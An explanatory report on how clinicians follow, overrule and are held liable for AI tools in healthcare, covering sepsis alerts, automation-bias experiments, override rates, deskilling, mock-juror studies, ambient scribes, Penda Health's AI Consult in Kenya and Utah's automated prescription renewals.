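Adam Hart, an experienced nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system issued a sepsis alert. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

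Scientific American's account rests mainly on Hart's recollection. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the developer of the alert as unknown and gives no date for the event, so the case is not evidence about any particular product.

Hart objected to the treatment, and the alert may have been correct. A sepsis score estimates whether a patient has or will develop sepsis, and the instruction to give fluids comes from the protocol. Even a perfectly accurate model could have led to the same argument. A protocol that required staff to check for kidney failure before giving fluids, or that let the bedside nurse pause the treatment and call a doctor, might have prevented it.

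The case also shows how an alert can strengthen one colleague's position against another's. The charge nurse could cite the hospital's system, while Hart had only what he had seen at the bedside. He could refuse to give the fluids, but somebody else might have given them, and he could not order a different treatment. The plan changed because a doctor with the authority to change it happened to be within earshot.

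### Nurses as go-betweens at Duke

Duke had tried automated alerts before Sepsis Watch, but they had worn staff out without improving outcomes. With Sepsis Watch, the hospital gave the alerts to rapid-response nurses, who deal with emergencies throughout the building. The nurse sees every emergency patient as a coloured card on a tablet. She reads the charts of those who are at high risk or already meet the criteria for sepsis, and phones the senior emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat them.

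This does not formally change the doctor's authority, but it required a nurse who had never seen the patient to suggest to a doctor, often a stranger, that he might be missing something. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. To make the calls go better, the nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, and mentioned details from the chart to show they had read it. One said she did not argue with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and she was looking at a screen.

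The doctors found the calls disruptive, and one complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. Epic's first model had much the same problem. According to one nurse, some doctors at first feared being sued if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. They were free to reject the nurse's suggestion, but doing so would look like ignoring a warning if things went wrong.

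In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts repair work because the nurses mended working relationships that the new system had disrupted. They argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work. The nurses' work was harder because nobody could explain an individual score. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that one nurse wrongly believed the system searched records for keywords, and that a doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were.

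The nurses gained some influence over the system. Several had helped to design it, and Duke changed its training and documentation in response to their feedback. After the interviews, the hospital also stopped requiring calls about patients once a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. These findings come from 15 volunteers at one hospital, including four who had helped to develop the programme. They are good evidence of how staff negotiated decisions but cannot show whether patients did better.

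An alert can also help junior staff be heard. In *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, a study of English hospitals, staff described alerts as one "piece of the puzzle", and one participant thought they would support junior colleagues in asking for more help. A nurse can point to the alert when raising concerns that a doctor might otherwise dismiss.

### Evidence on patient outcomes

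Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, also has nurses screen alerts before they reach the bedside. Its Advance Alert Monitor scans records every hour for patients at risk of deterioration. The nurses work off-site, and Kaiser Permanente (2020) says their screening spares ward staff unnecessary interruptions. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at 21 hospitals with similar patients whom the system was not yet monitoring. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in the monitored group, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%.

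The evidence is strong for a study without random assignment, though other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. The study evaluated the model, off-site nurses and rapid-response teams together, so it does not isolate the effect of the score. Death rates also don't show whether a ward nurse could decline to act. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. He said hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams.

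If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more accurate than the Epic alerts in the 2021 study, about 12% of which were correct. His complaint is compatible with the fall in deaths, because requiring a bedside check for every alert can save lives across 21 hospitals even if it sometimes sends a nurse to the wrong patient.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, replaced a simpler rule that raised an alert whenever a patient had at least two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. The main study of outcomes followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. The study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics,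 and found lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick with slow responses and cannot show how the patients would have fared without TREWS. Clinicians may also respond faster when the signs are clear or the shift is quiet, and statistical adjustment can only partly account for this. The study gives some indication of who decided, since its main comparison depends on clinicians reviewing and confirming an alert.

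Randomised trials give better evidence that alerts themselves make a difference. The same review describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which staff saw a sepsis flag and a pharmacist was notified too. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. SCREEN, a 2025 trial by Arabi and colleagues that Critical Care Reviews summarises, introduced electronic sepsis screening to hospital wards in random order. It found that fewer patients died in hospital once their ward had the screening.

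The largest reported effect comes from CONCERN, an early warning system. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that its score draws on how often and when nurses assess a patient. A nurse who senses that something is wrong tends to check more often, and the software turns this pattern into a risk level that the whole team can see. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, tested whether showing the score to care teams helped patients. According to a summary by Peter Liu, the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. With the system, the risk of dying in hospital at any given time was about 36% lower, and stays were about a tenth shorter.

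Epic's first model and CONCERN both learn from what clinicians already suspect. This was a weakness in Epic's model, because it warned doctors about what they already suspected. CONCERN passes a nurse's worry to doctors who may not have heard it, and so may give the nurse's judgement more weight in the team's decisions. The trial measured patient outcomes and did not establish whether nurses' judgement gained weight. CONCERN's score depends on nurses having time for extra checks. On a short-staffed ward, a worried nurse who cannot get back to the patient may leave no pattern for the software to detect.

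## Why clinicians follow or overrule a tool

Beebe and Hart each thought an alert had led to the wrong instruction for their patient. Beebe drew the blood anyway, and Hart refused to give the fluids. Hospitals that rely on staff to catch a tool's mistakes need them to refuse, as Hart did, when the tool is wrong and to follow it when it is right. In experiments, doctors and nurses accept a good deal of wrong advice and reject a good deal of correct advice, and the balance varies widely between studies.

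### Automation bias

In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave some doctors flawed advice from a language model. All 44 doctors were in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

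About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had more than 12 minutes for each case, so haste probably does not explain the whole gap. Because no group worked without AI, part of the gap may reflect help the second group missed rather than harm from following errors. Training and the freedom to ignore advice did not fully protect these doctors, but the trial cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

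*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Most of this research is on doctors, but the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine doctors. Each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and learned after every case whether the advice had been correct, so they could have worked out quite quickly that the tool was unreliable. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). On average they reported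 less trust in the wrong advice than in the right advice, so many seem to have had doubts they did not act on. The participants came from a paid online panel, nobody verified their credentials, and they lost points for mistakes but harmed no patient. Nurses on a real ward might be more careful, or they might have less time to check the advice.

Seeing how patients respond may not correct the error either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into groups highly sensitive and barely sensitive to a medicine. The two groups responded equally to treatment, but the doctors struggled to learn this from the results.

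Even so, taking a tool's advice can make clinicians more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an answer from CORA. CORA is a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so a doctor who never changed an answer would usually have done worse.

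### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Showing clinicians why a tool gave its answer has not reliably helped them spot faulty reasoning, though it is often proposed for that purpose. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

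The CORA study suggests that doctors are more likely to follow a model's answer when its cited sources seem to support it. Doctors in the study rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. Those who started with the right answer and then received a wrong one from CORA kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a plausible wrong answer may have led doctors both to see support and to change their minds. Still, an explanation that makes advice more convincing will also make some wrong advice more convincing.

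A warning about how reliable a particular answer is may work better. In a later trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings from the assessments of three other language models. The doctors who saw them scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The lights can only warn of errors that the other models do not share, and whoever picks those models and decides when a light turns red gains some influence over the diagnosis.

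### Time and paperwork

The review of medical education also notes that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully oversee a tool if their organisation gives them neither the time nor the information to inspect its output.

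In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 AI-supported estimates and had to judge, among other things, whether each sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They switched from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one in 38 cases, or about 7%. Time pressure made little difference to how often this happened, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. There were too few switches to test this pattern statistically.

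A ward clinician who is short of time also has to consider whether following or overruling a tool takes more work. Following the sepsis protocol at UC Davis was quicker than finding a doctor to approve an exception. With prescribing software, overruling is usually quicker, because a doctor can close a warning and carry on with the order. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians in some hospitals override more than 90% of medication alerts. It warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. Lack of time can therefore lead clinicians to follow a tool too often or too rarely, depending on which option the hospital has made quicker.

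Some apparent dismissals are sensible clinical decisions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6%). Their most common reason, chosen 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Others said that they would review the patient's chart or discuss the treatment with the patient. Taking a second reading before adding a drug is an exercise of judgement, but the record looks the same if a doctor chose that reason only to get rid of the alert.

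### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also turn down good advice when they have time to consider it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases, about 10%. Dermatologists who were right kept their answer against wrong AI advice 86% of the time. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy by about one percentage point.

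In the CORA study, doctors in the same specialty adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases they had got wrong. The two results do not conflict, because one group judged images and the other answered written questions with sources to read. But together they make it unlikely that doctors have a fixed tendency to defer to AI or to distrust it.

Doctors can also gain little from a language model that outperforms them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, though the trial used written cases, which suit a language model better than a patient who gives a muddled history.

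Experience seems to make clinicians harder to persuade, whether or not they are right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%. Across all levels of experience, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts remained more confident than non-experts regardless of whether the AI was right.

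### What an override rate can show

Hospitals can easily count how often staff overrule a tool, but this rate can be a misleading measure of whether human oversight works. In a hypothetical example, a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, and staff on two wards each overrule it 20 times. The table compares these wards with the real responses that Choudhury and colleagues collected.

| | Tool right, followed | Tool right, overruled | Tool wrong, followed | Tool wrong, overruled | Override rate |
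|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 20% |
| Ward B | 62 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 20% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 568 | 112 | 374 | 374 | 34% |

Staff on ward A overruled 18 of the tool's 20 mistakes and two of its correct answers. Staff on ward B overruled two mistakes and 18 correct answers. If overruling a mistake always leads to the right decision, ward A gets 96 of 100 decisions right and ward B gets 64. Ward B would have got 80 right by following the tool every time. Both wards overruled the tool 20 times, so a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart.

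The best possible override rate also depends on the tool. If nine alerts in ten are false, a 90% override rate might reflect excellent judgement or staff dismissing alerts without reading them. If a tool is right 95% of the time, staff who overrule it in 20% of cases must be wrong to do so in at least 15 of every 100 cases. A rate of zero is the most informative, because it means nobody is catching an imperfect tool's errors.

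To complete a table like this one, a hospital has to find out when the tool was right, which can be hard to tell once staff have acted on an alert. If a patient receives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and stays well, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have had sepsis. A hospital could ask clinicians who have not seen the score to review a sample of cases, including some with no alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also look at why staff overrode alerts, how quickly they responded and what happened to patients afterwards, which takes much more work than counting clicks.

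### Loss of skill

A clinician needs independent judgement to overrule a tool for good reasons, and years of relying on the tool could weaken that judgement. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

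The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. Another study had found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking polyps, which Zhou suggests could be how the skill fades. But the patients seen before and after AI arrived differed somewhat, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. The heavier workload alone might have left doctors tired or hurried, causing them to miss more adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

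A Norwegian trial with a stronger design for this question found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured skill by the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

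| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This does not rule out the Polish result, because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, where a randomised trial cited by Sánchez found much of AI's benefit, and because three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In contrast to the Polish result, a small study of training, also from Poland, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy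 training*).

Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence is mixed and mostly concerns one visual task. The colonoscopy studies measured what doctors found without AI. They did not test whether doctors who have lost some skill also become less willing or able to overrule a tool. Testing that would require a separate study, as would measuring how sepsis alerts affect nurses' ability to recognise sepsis.

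### Fear of blame

Even clinicians who are fairly sure a tool is wrong may worry about having to defend that view later. Most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A doctor who carelessly follows a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice claim, much as if the doctor had misread a test. If a tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor who ignores it may also face a claim. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist expected to be at fault if a patient died after a doctor had simply trusted the machine, and others worried about what would happen when they disagreed with it.

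Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility for an AI tool's errors. Zhang, Mohindroo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, imagine an AI triage tool that classes chest pain as non-urgent in a patient who then has a heart attack. They find no clear legal answer on whether the clinician, the developer or the institution would be responsible.

In the meantime, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying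 less liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
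|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. By 2023 the benefit of agreement among US adults was 0.42 points, and some of the differences among Germans could have been due to chance. Doctors who agreed with the AI still had the higher average rating in every comparison. US jurors in 2020 rated doctors who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave standard care lower than doctors who followed that advice. This matters because doctors who overrule a tool in this way might assume that standard care will protect them.

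Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger penalty in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same each time. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong lowered the share siding with the patient from one-half to one-third.

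A penalty of this kind can give a doctor a reason to choose the worse option for the patient. Tobia and colleagues split the risk of liability into two parts, the chance of harm and the chance that a jury then blames the doctor. Suppose a doctor believes that following a recommendation would harm 10 patients in 100 and overruling it would harm 5. Suppose juries would blame 30% of doctors who followed the advice and 70% of those who overruled it. Following would then lead to 3 findings of liability per 100 patients (10 × 0.3) and overruling to 3.5 (5 × 0.7). The doctor would be slightly safer in court by choosing the option that harms twice as many patients. With a small enough penalty or a large enough difference in harm, the option that is better for the patient would also be safer for the doctor.

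These experiments are better evidence of public attitudes than of verdicts. Participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. But settlements partly reflect what lawyers expect a jury to do, and doctors can fear a lawsuit without knowing the odds. Some of the emergency doctors at Duke feared being sued if they rejected a sepsis warning.

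Hospitals may be able to reduce the penalty by changing how radiologists work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people another hypothetical case and varied how the radiologist had used the AI. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice would also take up some of the time hospitals hope AI will save.

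### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of nurses' repair work at Duke, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, while the technology and the organisations behind it keep their reputations. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The idea overlaps with accountability-authority asymmetry, but adds a claim about who escapes blame.

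Legal experts mostly hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, and half of the participants in Bernstein's study sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed. If the law is as unclear as Zhang and colleagues believe, a patient's lawyer may also find it easiest to pursue the clinician named on the chart first.

For doctors, the mock-juror evidence supports a narrower claim than Elish's. In Tobia's experiment, doctors who followed harmful AI advice received some of the mildest judgements, when they should have received the harshest if the nearest human simply absorbed a system's failures. In Bernstein's, people judged a radiologist no more harshly when the AI had failed too than when there was no AI. They were harshest on the radiologist who missed something that the AI had found. This suggests that doctors attract extra blame when they disagree with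 a tool and turn out to be wrong, but get some protection when they go along with a faulty one, which gives them a reason to defer.

Neither experiment tests the rest of Elish's argument. Participants judged only the doctor, so the results don't show whether vendors and hospitals escape blame. The doctors were also free to reject the advice, whereas Elish is concerned with people who have little control. Her description is much closer to the situation of a nurse who has five minutes to respond to an alert and, under the protocol, needs a doctor's approval to override it. An employer or a licensing board is also more likely than a jury to judge that nurse. A fair test would vary how much freedom the nurse had and ask people to divide the blame among her, the hospital and the vendor.

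## Software that writes the record, advises, or acts on its own

In the experiments on deference and blame, a doctor received a recommendation and accepted or rejected it. Some newer software gives less opportunity to do this because it writes the notes used in later decisions or completes a task without making a recommendation to anyone.

### Notes, summaries and draft replies

An ambient scribe records and transcribes the conversation between a clinician and a patient, then drafts a note of the visit for the clinician to correct and sign. Similar software condenses a long chart into a page, prepares shift handovers, or drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinician keeps formal authority over every word, but any text she leaves unchanged goes into the record by default.

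The next nurse reads that record before meeting the patient, risk scores use data from it, and an insurer may consult it before paying. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he stopped taking a blood-pressure pill because it made him dizzy. If the draft records that he stopped the pill but omits the dizziness, he looks like a patient who ignores advice, and the next doctor may restart the drug.

A clinician who reads the draft can spot a detail that the software made up. An omission is harder to catch, because she can notice it only by remembering the conversation. Omissions in chart summaries and handovers are even harder to catch, because people read a summary to avoid reading the whole chart, and the nurse coming on shift may never have met the patient.

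Di Palma and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians in which one ambient scribe reduced the time they spent on notes, while a second made no statistically significant difference. The notes occasionally contained inaccuracies that mattered clinically. To decide how carefully staff should check the notes, a hospital needs to know more precisely what share of the statements in them are wrong and what share of the important things said in the room are missing. Measuring omissions requires comparing notes with recordings. Counting edits is much easier, but a low editing rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since clinicians may leave a draft alone because it is right or because they did not read it.

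Checking AI output is also work. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) imagine a night shift in which a nurse looks for errors in AI chart summaries and suggests corrections. They based the fictional nurse on the experiences of real nurses, so the scene illustrates this kind of work but doesn't show how common it is.

Scribes may also make patients appear sicker. According to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, many physicians say that scribes reduce burnout and paperwork, but insurers and regulators worry that the tools inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses may be real ones that a hurried doctor would have left out. Either way, a longer list can raise a patient's score in any model that counts conditions, even though the patient is no sicker.

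When software drafts replies, patients cannot tell whether a nurse wrote a message or only approved it unless the clinic tells them, as some laws require.

### Advice during a visit in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to check the record of each visit. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model, and a colour comes back in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up with a reason and a suggested action, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged.

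*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

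OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors on the panel. Those doctors judged care from the notes alone, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore come from fuller notes.

Formally, the clinical officer kept every decision. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues whose alerts were generated but not shown to them. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and set out to reduce the number left unresolved. They tracked the share of each officer's visits that ended with a red alert outstanding, told officers how they ranked against their peers and arranged weekly coaching. The share fell substantially. Officers could still disagree with an alert,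 but doing so now worsened their ranking, which did not distinguish those who had a good reason from those who had not read the alert. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the tool began as an assistant and took on some of the manager's role.

Penda also learned that advice can come too late to use. At first it ran the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

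A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when their clinical officer had the tool. It randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Officers with the tool again wrote better notes, but the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use or treatment of high blood pressure.

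An expert panel in this trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the other 716 choices came from officers who had followed at least some of the advice, since only 232 had followed none. Too much deference to the tool was probably not the main problem at Penda. Patients could not ask about any of this because, as epocrates notes, they never saw the tool.

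The trial could easily have missed some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Rare catches like this would hardly show up in a two-week count of treatment failures.

Asking a language model to reconsider its advice is a poor way for a clinician to check it. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten models in which asking "Are you sure?", without giving new clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy overall because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

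### Whose objective the advice serves

Di Palma and colleagues also argue that a model may favour different outcomes depending on whether it is prompted from the perspective of an insurer, an institution, a clinician or a patient, even when the clinical facts are the same. They cite no experiment that measured this. The rule for setting thresholds shows how it could happen without anyone getting a fact wrong.

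Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke has a 30% chance that another week of rehabilitation will let her go home instead of to a nursing home. The week is worth providing if this chance is above a threshold that weighs the loss from a wasted week against the gain from a successful one. A prompt written from the patient's standpoint might set the gain at nine times the loss, which gives a threshold of 10%, so the model recommends the week. If the prompt is written for the insurer, it might set the gain and loss as equal. The threshold is then 50%, and the model recommends against the week. Both recommendations use the same 30% estimate, and a more accurate one would not settle the disagreement.

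An organisation can easily adjust a model's priorities, as Penda did with its tool. Penda's staff wrote a prompt containing local guidelines, a definition of each category and examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for missing parts of a patient's history. The missing items were reasonable to ask about, but acting on all of them would have changed Penda's working habits too drastically, so staff edited the prompt to set a more lenient threshold. That was a sensible decision for a busy clinic, but an insurer or a hospital with a budget to meet could edit a prompt in the same way, and a clinician who sees only the advice would not know.

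A model meant to serve patients can reduce their influence if it guesses what they want. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values. Many of the tools predicted preferences from data, while few helped patients work out their own priorities. Most were theoretical or at an early stage. Such predictions might help when a patient is unconscious, but patients who can speak should be able to state their own preferences.

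### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that relax some state rules. The telehealth company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under one of these agreements around the start of 2026. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, chooses a medicine and answers a chatbot's questions. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Is AI the right prescription* (2026). If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, the patient goes to one of the company's telehealth doctors.

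Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the software launched with a list of 190 common medicines, at $4 per renewal. The list excluded pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. The software can renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed, and it cannot change the treatment plan.

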